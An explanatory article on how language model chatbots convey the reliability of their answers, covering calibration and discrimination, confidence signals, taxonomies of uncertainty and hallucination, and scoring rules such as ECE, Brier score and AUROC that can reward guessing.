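# Communicating the Accuracy and Uncertainty of Language Model Answers to Users

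## Accuracy, confidence and the ways an answer can signal them

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to write one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about medicine, law, homework and gardening. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong, and the wrong answers are usually as fluent as the right ones. Statisticians, computer scientists and psychologists have worked on how to tell users which answers they can rely on.

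In May 2025, for the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked it to give the day and month, and only if it knew them. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

A user who asks once sees one date, and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from a correct one. The user does not see the probability the model computed for those digits, the other dates it would have produced on another try, or how often it gets birthdays right. Detail does not show that an answer is correct either. When the same researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title with a university and a year, and every title and every year was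 wrong.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers to a stated set of questions, or of claims within those answers, that are correct. Confidence is a number or phrase that expresses how likely a particular answer is to be correct.

Confidence can be evaluated separately for calibration and discrimination. It is well calibrated if it matches how often answers are correct, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, even if the confidence values are too high or too low overall. Psychologists who study how people judge their own knowledge call this "metacognitive sensitivity". *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a common measure of discrimination, the probability that a randomly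 chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is 50% when confidence carries no information about correctness.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 90 right. Model A attaches 90% confidence to every answer. Model B attaches 100% to 80 answers, all of them correct, and 50% to the other 20, of which ten are correct. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but a user of Model B can catch all ten errors by checking 20 answers, while a user of Model A has to check all 100. If we draw one correct and one wrong answer at random from Model B, the correct one has higher confidence eight times in nine and equal confidence the ninth time, whereas the two always have equal confidence for Model A.

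Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare a similar pair of models, both right 90% of the time, and attribute the difference between them to calibration. That does not quite fit their own definition, under which a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Model A and Model B differ in discrimination. The paper is right, though, that discrimination alone is not enough. If Model B attached 95% confidence to its 20 doubtful answers instead of 50%, the ranking would not change, but a user would have little reason to check those 20 answers.

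Real tests have produced results close to Model A. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several confidence signals on 842 questions that small open models from the Qwen2.5 family got right only 28% of the time. The models' stated confidence, once rescaled, clustered around that average. Its calibration error, the usual measure, was about half that of another signal, agreement among repeated answers (0.033 against 0.068), but it did only half as well at separating right answers from wrong ones.

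### One answer and the average

An accuracy figure applies to a particular model on a particular set of questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) reports that the most frequent answer from GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was correct in 52% of results on graduate-level multiple-choice questions and 24% on competition mathematics. Neither figure is a good guide to the model's accuracy on a question about tax deadlines. Even for a question from one of those two sets, the figure is the chance that an answer is correct before anyone has looked at it, so it is the same for every answer in the set.

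Calibration describes a group of answers. Whether a single answer given with 70% confidence turns out right or wrong, the result doesn't show that 70% was the wrong number. Developers therefore need many answers to test a confidence signal, although users see it on one answer at a time.

When an answer is long, it may also be unclear what the stated confidence refers to. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, point out that a complex response can be broadly correct and still contain inaccurate details, and that some questions are subjective and have no single right answer. A figure of 80% beside five paragraphs might be the probability that the main conclusion is correct, that each individual claim is correct, or that the whole text is free of error, and these probabilities can be very different.

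### Where a confidence signal comes from

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's confidence directly. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. According to a review in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), most of these measures come from one of three sources, which differ in the access and computing they require.

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Runs of the model |
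|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How probable the model's calculations make this wording | Internal probabilities | One |
| Agreement among samples | How often repeated attempts give the same answer | Text only | Many, often 10 to 50 |
| Verbalized confidence | What the model writes about its own certainty | Text only | One |

A language model computes token probabilities as part of generating text. Before it produces each token (a word or word piece), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities because more numbers below one are multiplied together, so researchers usually correct for length. For a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For a question about an obscure person's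 birthday, the model would probably spread the probability thinly over many dates.

The weakness of this signal is that it concerns wording. As Liao and Vaughan explain, a model may look uncertain about a correct answer only because there are several good ways to phrase it. A popular misconception, by contrast, can receive a high probability. The number also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of fixed answers from five open models in different contexts. The same answers had an average score of 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

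Researchers measure agreement by asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counting how often the answers match. Better versions count answers as matching if they mean the same thing. Some researchers also reword the question. In the birthday example, three attempts gave three different dates, so even a very small sample would have shown that the model was guessing.

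A model can also repeat the same mistake, however. Ding analysed runs in which 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question. On the graduate-level multiple-choice set, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement less often and was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement results. Ding suggests that possible causes include a memorized shortcut, a misconception or a bias towards options in a particular position. Agreement predicted correctness in every comparison, but weakly. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, and the exact rates will differ for newer ones, but the mechanism is general. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites work that found "high-certainty hallucinations",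 false statements that a model produces with high certainty, across a range of models and tasks.

Verbalized confidence is whatever the model writes about its own certainty, such as "80%", "fairly sure" or "I may be wrong". It is easy to obtain from any chatbot. But the model generates these words the same way it generates the rest of its text, so they can reflect patterns learned in training. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted percentages in different kinds of writing and found that 100% is exceedingly common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty. Developers later train models to produce answers that people prefer, which seems to favor confident wording further. In one study that Ulmer and colleagues review, the models used to score answers in place of human raters gave hedged statements negative scores.

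Ghosh and colleagues found a mismatch between the confidence models stated and their decisions to answer or pass. They asked the models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also asked the same questions under a rule that gave one point for a correct answer, took away two for a wrong one and gave zero for a pass. At 90% confidence, answering has an expected gain of 0.7 points, and passing is the better choice only below about 67%. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

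The three signals are therefore likely to disagree. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence on the same answers. The worst failures occurred where the token probabilities were spread out but the model still stated high confidence. However, research summarized in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models compute their stated confidence while generating the answer, using internal information beyond the token probabilities. Much of this evidence comes from small models (the largest that Ghosh and colleagues tested has seven billion parameters), and the gaps may differ in size for large commercial models.

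Researchers disagree about which signal is best, partly because they have asked different questions. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the stated confidence of the then-current versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the error. Steyvers and Peters conclude from other studies that measures based on token probabilities tend to be better at discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. Both findings can be true because calibration and discrimination are different properties. Kim and Kang add another explanation for the disagreement. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing only the text in front of the answer changed which signal was better calibrated. A claim that one signal is better than another therefore means little without the exact prompt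 and measure used.

### What reaches the user

Users of a chatbot see text. Token probabilities stay inside the system, and few people will ask the same question 50 times. Unless a developer turns these signals into something visible, the user is left with whatever the model happens to write. Liao and Vaughan describe two choices that a designer faces here: how precise to be (a probability, or just low, medium and high) and whether to use words, numbers or something visual. In practice, information about reliability takes these forms:

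- A general disclaimer is a fixed warning about the whole product, such as the line "Confidence isn't reliability" on the help page OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*
- A hedge is a word or phrase of doubt within the answer, and its meaning can be loose: according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people split between reading "possible" as close to 0% and close to 50%.
- A percentage or label stands beside the answer, like the "85%" and "high confidence" marks in the mock-ups that Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested for *When Should I Trust This?*
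- Highlighting marks the particular words or passages that are most likely to be wrong or to need a change.
- Sources are links or citations, now common in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that let the reader check a claim, although the model may misrepresent a source or invent one.
- Abstention means that the model declines to answer, or writes "I don't know", instead of guessing.
- A published test score gives the model's average accuracy on some set of questions, usually in a document that the user of a chatbot never opens.

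A disclaimer or a test score is the same for every answer, so it cannot help a user decide which answers to check. Hedges, percentages, highlighting and abstention can vary with the answer, but they are only as informative as the signal they are based on. A user who sees "85%" cannot tell whether it was calculated from token probabilities or repeated samples, or whether the model wrote it as part of its answer. Sources instead give users evidence, which they have to check and judge themselves.

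In other settings, people can cope with unreliable information by comparing several search results or asking a person to clarify. For language models, however, "there are no well-established norms or practices" for systematically evaluating the accuracy or certainty of answers, or for conveying it to users, according to Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, sorts this uncertainty by its source.

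## Proposed classifications of uncertainty and of errors

In May 2024, Prabhudesai and colleagues published a taxonomy that divides the uncertainty of an answer into outcome variability (the outcome varies), model uncertainty (the model lacks information) and prompt ambiguity (the question is unclear). They separate these because each calls for a different reply.

Outcome variability is aleatory uncertainty, meaning it comes from real variation that more knowledge would not remove. For example, the distance, time of day and usual traffic give a good estimate of how long it takes to drive from the South Ferry terminal to Columbus Circle in Manhattan, but the drive will still take longer on some days than on others. A reliable answer gives a range, such as 20 to 45 minutes, and ideally how often the actual time falls within it.

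Model uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge and more information could reduce it. For example, a model trained in 2023 has no data on the 2024 version of a car. If a user asks for a figure about that car, the model can report the gap or estimate a range from earlier versions, or the system can look the figure up. Gaps also arise when publishers block their text from training or when the training data are a skewed sample.

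Prompt ambiguity means that the question has no clear answer until the user adds a missing detail. A car's fuel economy, for instance, differs between city and highway driving. The system can give both figures or ask which one the user wants. People leave out such details to save effort, or because they have not yet worked out what they want to know.

One request can involve all three kinds of uncertainty. Suppose someone asks how long it takes to get from New York to London by train. The user may mean London, Ontario, or may mean London in the UK and have typed "train" instead of "plane". This is prompt ambiguity, and the system should ask which is meant. If the user wants to fly to the UK, the question is clear, but the model may have no data on flight times. It can then estimate the time from the distance and the average speed of a plane, and tell the user that this is an estimate. Flight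 times also vary with winds and airport delays, so the final answer should be a range even if the model has complete data. The user could not have learned from a "40% confident" label on the first reply that the question needed fixing.

### The demonstration on GPT-3.5

Prabhudesai and colleagues also explored whether the three types can be told apart from a model's output. They wrote templates for four kinds of question that a car buyer might ask:

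- For prompt ambiguity, they asked for the cargo space of a real SUV without mentioning whether the rear seats were up or down.
- For model uncertainty, they asked for the cargo space of a vehicle that does not exist.
- For outcome variability, they asked for the delivery time between two places.
- For a case without uncertainty, they asked for the length of a well-documented vehicle.

They put these questions to GPT-3.5, a now-retired OpenAI model, and examined the number in each answer in four ways. They recorded its token probability, asked the model for 25 guesses in a single reply, looked at the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and ran the same question 25 separate times at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is.

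The single token probability was a poor guide to correctness, and even a well-calibrated number could not have identified the type of uncertainty. The 25 guesses in one reply did not separate the types well either, because some questions about a well-documented vehicle also produced a fairly even spread of guesses.

The five most likely tokens were more useful. About half the time, ambiguous questions gave several answers with two clear peaks. The fictional vehicle gave a low, flat spread, delivery times gave a mixture of roughly bell-shaped curves around the expected answer, and the well-documented length gave one sharp peak. The 25 runs gave comparable results and showed the multiple peaks of ambiguous questions more consistently, but they needed 25 model calls instead of one.

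This was a small exploration. The researchers described the shapes of the distributions but gave no error rate for sorting questions by shape. Every question was about vehicles and had a numerical answer. Each was written to contain only one type of uncertainty, but the researchers expect real questions to mix types. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, already did not provide the five most likely tokens.

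*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests a similar division on a larger scale. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions, all checked by human annotators. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, one accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one leaves out so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for more. The researchers then ran 16 methods of scoring uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and measured how much better the remaining answers were after they discarded the most uncertain ones. On their scale, 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is perfect.

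Averaged over the five models, every method did best when there was one correct answer. Verbalized confidence scored 0.61 on those questions and only 0.26 when several answers were acceptable, although the drop was much smaller for GPT-4.1 than for Llama. The reason is clearest for token probabilities. If *N* answers are equally good, a model that has learned them all gives each a probability of 1/*N*. The usual uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of that probability, log *N*, so it rises with the number of correct answers. A model asked to name a desert animal can therefore appear to be guessing when it has spread its probability over a dozen correct species.

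Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered it consistently, so token probabilities and agreement among samples were both high. This differs from the two peaks from GPT-3.5, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. An SUV has two published cargo figures, and a model has probably seen both, while the newer questions replace a name with a vague expression.

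The two papers also consider different kinds of variation. Delivery times vary in the world, so a user asking about one needs a range. A question about desert animals has several correct answers, and any of them will do, since only the model's choice among them varies. In a limited test, the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline in performance. Two methods worked on GPT-3.5, but only repeated sampling could be used on the newer models because they don't expose their token probabilities.

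### Whether two kinds of uncertainty are enough

Many researchers use only the two older categories, aleatory and epistemic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this split is too narrow for a model that can hold a conversation. They also show that researchers define the two terms in contradictory ways.

Their main example can be told with a coin. Suppose that a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two: the coin always lands heads, or it always lands tails. A common definition uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and divides it like this:

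total uncertainty = average entropy within each hypothesis (aleatory) + disagreement between the hypotheses (epistemic)

If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the total uncertainty is one bit. Each hypothesis predicts the next toss with certainty, so the aleatory part is zero and the whole bit is epistemic, which is the maximum. (For a coin known to be fair, the whole bit would be aleatory.) Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many hypotheses are still possible. By their definition, the same learner has almost no epistemic uncertainty, because only two of infinitely many hypotheses are left. Still others measure how far a question lies from the training data, so their result depends on what those data were.

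The formula is hard to apply to a language model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that a deployed model is a single set of weights, and so a single hypothesis. Because there is no second hypothesis to disagree with it, the formula counts all of the model's uncertainty as aleatory, even when the cause is missing knowledge. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as several slightly different versions of the model. Kirchhof and colleagues also review experiments on many methods from machine learning more broadly, in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so in practice they measured nearly the same thing.

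Conversation also makes uncertainty harder to classify. When a user has left something out, the chatbot cannot remove the uncertainty using only what the user has written so far, so the uncertainty is aleatory. If the chatbot can ask, the uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. If it then decides to stop asking, the uncertainty becomes aleatory again. Kirchhof and colleagues take this argument from the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the person building the model chooses the label, and that the label shows others which uncertainties that person intends to reduce.

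Kirchhof and colleagues propose three directions for research instead:

- Underspecification uncertainty arises when the user has not made the task clear, or has left out context that the answer depends on. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. According to a study they cite, 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, contain ambiguities of this kind.
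- Interactive learning means asking the user follow-up questions to reduce that uncertainty. The system has to decide what to ask and when to stop, since too many questions will drive the user away. The user may not know the missing detail either.
- Output uncertainty is whatever remains when the system answers. Kirchhof and colleagues want the answer to explain which possibilities are still open, why, and what information would settle the matter.

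Only underspecification is a source of uncertainty. Interactive learning is a way to reduce uncertainty, and output uncertainty concerns how to communicate what remains. Underspecification is also largely the same as the prompt ambiguity that Prabhudesai and colleagues had already added to the aleatory and epistemic categories, so the objection applies more to the two-way split than to their taxonomy. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that "aleatory" and "epistemic" are still useful as rough labels if authors define them, and that a plain number is better when another program has to act on the uncertainty.

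*Diagnostic Uncertainty* tests explained uncertainty without a fixed list of types. The researchers trained models to describe what they were missing, for example "I don't know how to find the length of side AB". They then supplied the missing piece and checked whether the answers improved. Accuracy rose 8% higher with these descriptions than with descriptions obtained by prompting alone, which suggests that the trained descriptions were closer to what kept the models from answering correctly.

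### Uncertainty in agents

A language model agent plans, uses tools such as search engines, and works through many steps, sometimes with other agents, so an error can enter long before the final answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* sorts 120 core papers by which of five sources the uncertainty comes from, how the researchers estimate or use it, and at which stage of the agent's work it arises.

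| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatory | An instruction with several valid readings | Ask for clarification |
| Epistemic | A missing or outdated fact | Look it up, or hand the task over |
| Tools and environment | Contradictory search results | Verify, or repeat the query |
| Accumulated | An early misreading that affects later steps | Go back and plan again |
| Between agents | Several agents that agree because they share an error | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

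The methods fall into eight families, including verbalized confidence, agreement among samples, token probabilities, abstention, and uncertainty-aware training. A ninth category covers benchmarks, surveys and analyses that introduce no method. The stages are planning, tool use, retrieval, memory, multi-step reasoning, and coordination between agents. A paper that repeats a search-based answer many times to find gaps in the model's knowledge would be classified under epistemic uncertainty, the sampling method and the retrieval stage. Sampling with retrieval is the most common pairing of method and stage, with 18 papers.

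Two annotators classified each paper independently. When they disagreed, a language model proposed a solution and a third annotator decided. A paper can have several labels for each question, so the 120 papers have 136 source labels, 210 method labels and 206 stage labels. Calibration is recorded separately because researchers can measure it for any method, and 59 papers report it. No source label was given to 32 papers, mostly because they are benchmarks or analyses that do not assume a particular source. The labels can overlap: uncertainty from an unreliable tool is epistemic if the agent lacks information about the tool's reliability, and aleatory if the tool is noisy. Gaps in the counts need some caution because the search terms came from the taxonomy's categories and may have missed work that uses other words. The paper also proposes a protocol for evaluating confidence over an agent's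 whole run.

The table classifies an unclear instruction as aleatory uncertainty, which the same paper defines as irreducible, but then recommends reducing it by asking the user. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also treats ambiguity as aleatory and irreducible, whereas *Why Don't You Know?* treats it as a separate source that clarification can remove. Two papers that report "aleatory uncertainty" may therefore be measuring different things. The classification also matters for testing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* cites a 2025 proof that agreement among samples is guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when aleatory uncertainty is zero. In the accompanying experiments, measures based on this agreement did little better than chance on ambiguous questions.

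### Ways in which an answer can be wrong

All of these categories cover reasons to doubt an answer. Another set describes what people find wrong with an answer when they check it.

The simplest error is a statement that is false about the world, such as the claim that Cape Town has hosted the Summer Olympics. A statement can also be false relative to a document the user supplied, as when a summary of a contract gives the wrong deadline. The reader needs only the document to check for this kind of error, but a statement that matches the document may still be false about the world. An outdated answer was once correct, so checking it against an older source would not reveal the error.

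Other answers fail even though the individual statements may be true. "A daily aspirin can help prevent heart attacks" lacks a needed caveat if the reader has a high risk of bleeding. An answer can also state a correct fact but cite a page that does not contain it. Another kind of failure is accepting a false premise. If a user asks about a bookstore that does not exist, the best reply is to correct that assumption, but a chatbot may instead describe the store's collection of novels.

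Researchers have mostly studied false and unsupported statements, which they call "hallucinations". Fact-checkers who test public chatbots, such as the British charity Full Fact, use their own criteria.

### Conflicting definitions of hallucination

The term "hallucination" came into use for programs that summarized or translated a given text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces concern about hallucination to 2020 work on summarization. Because these programs worked from a source text, researchers could distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An influential 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds something the source can neither confirm nor refute, though it may well be true.

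Chatbots often answer without a source text, so researchers had to decide what to compare the answers with. Another 2023 survey, by Huang and colleagues, divided hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or presents invented ones. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the supplied context, or contradicts itself.

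Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reject that division. In their view a hallucination is inconsistent with something the model had access to. It is intrinsic if it conflicts with the input or lacks support there, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data. Whether a statement is true in the world is a separate matter, which they call factuality. Their own examples come out differently under the two schemes:

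| Answer | Bang and colleagues | Factuality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| In late 2024, a model with training data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics | Factual error, but no hallucination | Factuality hallucination |
| A document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars; asked where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris | Intrinsic hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination |
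| The model describes a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist | Extrinsic hallucination | Factuality hallucination |

Bang and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find and controversial. Second, the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when it has no information will hallucinate less, but it will not have learned any facts. Access to current sources, on the other hand, would correct the Tokyo answer.

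Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination is hard to apply because few people can inspect the training data of a commercial model. They use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have been trained on it. The definition also excludes some plain falsehoods, because a statement supported anywhere in the training data does not count as a hallucination. If a model repeats a false health claim from a web forum in its training data, the user is still misled. The distinction between hallucinations and other false statements is useful to developers who want to find the cause of an error, but it matters much less to users.

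Later papers have not settled on one scheme. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, still divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) presents both this division and the one between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, and says that a factuality hallucination can be intrinsic or extrinsic. According to *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the division into factuality and faithfulness confuses the source of an error with the standard used to judge it.

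Even papers that share the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" can mean different things by them. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) uses "intrinsic" for errors that come from a mismatch between what a model has learned and the facts, and "extrinsic" for errors caused by the model's lack of access to outside information. If a model has seen a person's correct birthday in training and still gives a wrong one, the error is extrinsic under Bang and colleagues' definition but intrinsic under the one in *Unmasking Hallucinations*.

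Papers also disagree about how to classify an unsupported sentence in a summary. The 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues classifies it as an extrinsic hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows Bang and colleagues and classifies it as intrinsic, even if the sentence is true.

The schemes also differ in how much they cover. *HAD* (2025) has 11 detailed categories, one of which covers answers that ignore a requested length, format or tone. Most users would probably not call an overlong reply a hallucination. A hallucination rate that includes such cases cannot be compared with one that counts only invented facts.

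None of the schemes in the table considers how the answer was worded. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points out that a false statement gets the same label whether the reader notices and discounts it or acts on it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly objects that tests that score only correctness treat a confident error and a suitably hedged one alike. Its own test assesses whether the response was appropriate given the information available to the model. Some of the questions are about outdated knowledge, and others ask for a value missing from a supplied document.

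### Answers that call for different judgments

Leo Lo, the dean of libraries at the University of Virginia, sorts answers into four types by their function. For some answers, "true or false" is not the main question. *The CARE approach for academic librarians* (Lo, 2026) offers the types as an aid to noticing differences, "not as a strict taxonomy". Lo explains them for a general audience in *How to know if you can trust an artificial intelligence chatbot's answer* (2026), a column on the Kansas Press Association's site.

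Users can check a factual answer, such as the year a university was founded, against a source. An interpretive answer rests on evidence that allows more than one conclusion. When Lo asked Google how much screen time is too much for teenagers, the AI-generated answer gave a limit of two hours and added that quality and context matter more than the number of hours. The American Academy of Pediatrics gives no exact amount for teenagers. Lo advises users to ask what evidence was left out and what the strongest evidence is for a different conclusion.

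Constructive answers are things the chatbot makes, such as a cover letter or a eulogy. A eulogy can be free of errors and still sound nothing like the person delivering it, so the user has to judge whether it suits the purpose and the audience. Strategic answers recommend what to do. Lo's example is whether to take a daily aspirin, which depends on the person's age, medical history and risk of bleeding. The user should ask what information the system would need before its advice could apply to them.

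Lo's types are a librarian's working tool, and the column reports no test of whether they help users. They do show where a confidence figure makes sense. "90% confident" has a clear meaning for the founding date of a university but none for a eulogy. For the aspirin question, it could refer to the medical facts or the advice. A single reply often contains several types, and its tone usually stays the same when it moves from a guideline to a recommendation.

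### One wrong answer under two schemes

The Tokyo answer shows why the source of uncertainty and the type of error need separate labels. In the taxonomy of Prabhudesai and colleagues, it is model uncertainty, because the question is clear and the outcome is fixed but the model has no data after September 2023. The model should look up the answer or mention the date its information ends. Under the scheme of Bang and colleagues, the answer is a factual error but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data.

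Neither label can be inferred from the other. The imaginary bookstore is also a case of model uncertainty, but its error is an extrinsic hallucination built on a false premise. A chatbot that gave a travel time for the train from New York to London in the UK would also be accepting a false premise, but the source of uncertainty would be prompt ambiguity, and the remedy would be to ask the user to clarify. In the Mars example, the answer is wrong even though the question and the document are both clear. An unqualified answer of "20 minutes" for the drive through Manhattan hides real variability but may be exactly right on a given day.

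A measure of uncertainty may catch some types of error and miss others. Agnimo and colleagues tested this with 46 measures on three small open models. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, most of the measures separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well or better. They performed much closer to chance at finding statements that a supplied document did not support. For one model, Llama 2 13B, the length of the answer identified such statements better than any of the 46 measures.

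The best measures for one task were also rarely the best for another. Agnimo and colleagues compared the measures' rankings across tasks on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and the average agreement was only 0.09 to 0.13. The models date from 2023, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, a developer who has tested a confidence signal only on trivia questions has little reason to assume it will flag errors in a summary.

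## Scoring rules and the incentive to guess

To compare confidence signals, researchers reduce a list of answers to a single score. The usual formulas use each answer's confidence *p*, between 0 and 1, and its outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The choice of formula matters because developers use scores to select and train models, and some formulas favor a model that guesses or overstates its confidence.

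### Three scores for confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort the *N* answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / *N*) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

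Brier score = (1/*N*) × sum over all answers of (*p* − *y*)²

For both of these, 0 is the best possible score. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual name for the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, and 1 is the best score:

AUROC = probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half

Model A and Model B from the earlier example each get 90 of 100 answers right. Model C is the overconfident variant of Model B, which states 95% confidence instead of 50% on its 20 doubtful answers.

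| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% on everything | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.50 |
| B: 100% or 50% | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.94 |
| C: 100% or 95% | 0.09 | 0.0905 | 0.94 |

Model A reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its answers all fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Correct and wrong answers get the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. A developer could therefore get a perfect ECE by measuring accuracy once and printing that figure beside every answer.

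ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 82% confidence, all correct, and ten at 88%, of which seven are correct. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With separate bins for 80–85% and 85–90%, confidence and accuracy differ by 18 points in each bin, so the ECE is 0.18. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

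AUROC has the opposite weakness, as it is the same for Models B and C. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination but does not show which one is poor. Models A and C get almost the same Brier score for different reasons.

The Brier score and AUROC can also rank real confidence signals differently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a confidence figure from Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Asking for the figure along with the answer gave the better Brier score (0.049 against 0.061), while asking afterwards whether the answer was true gave the better AUROC (0.959 against 0.937). The model made only eight errors, so neither difference is reliable.

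### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose an answer has a true chance *q* of being correct and the model reports *p*. The average Brier penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The model's report affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, while reporting either 0.9 or 0.3 gives 0.33. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the honest report gives the best average score.

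Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between confidence and outcome, without squaring. For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct, the average penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1. A model trained on that score would learn to report a confidence of 1 whenever its answer was more likely right than wrong.

The term *q*(1 − *q*) remains even when the model is perfectly honest. It is largest when *q* is 50%, so a Brier score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the quality of the model's confidence. Scores from different question sets are therefore hard to compare.

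### Why grading for accuracy favors guessing

Most benchmarks ignore confidence, awarding one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can never gain by abstaining under this scoring. If its best answer has a chance *p* of being correct, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, earns about 0.003 points on average.

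The formal proof assumes that the test-taker knows the grading rule and that one of a finite list of possible answers is correct, so at least one answer must have a chance above zero of being right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that this argument is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average. For open questions, guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some information about the answer.

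Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

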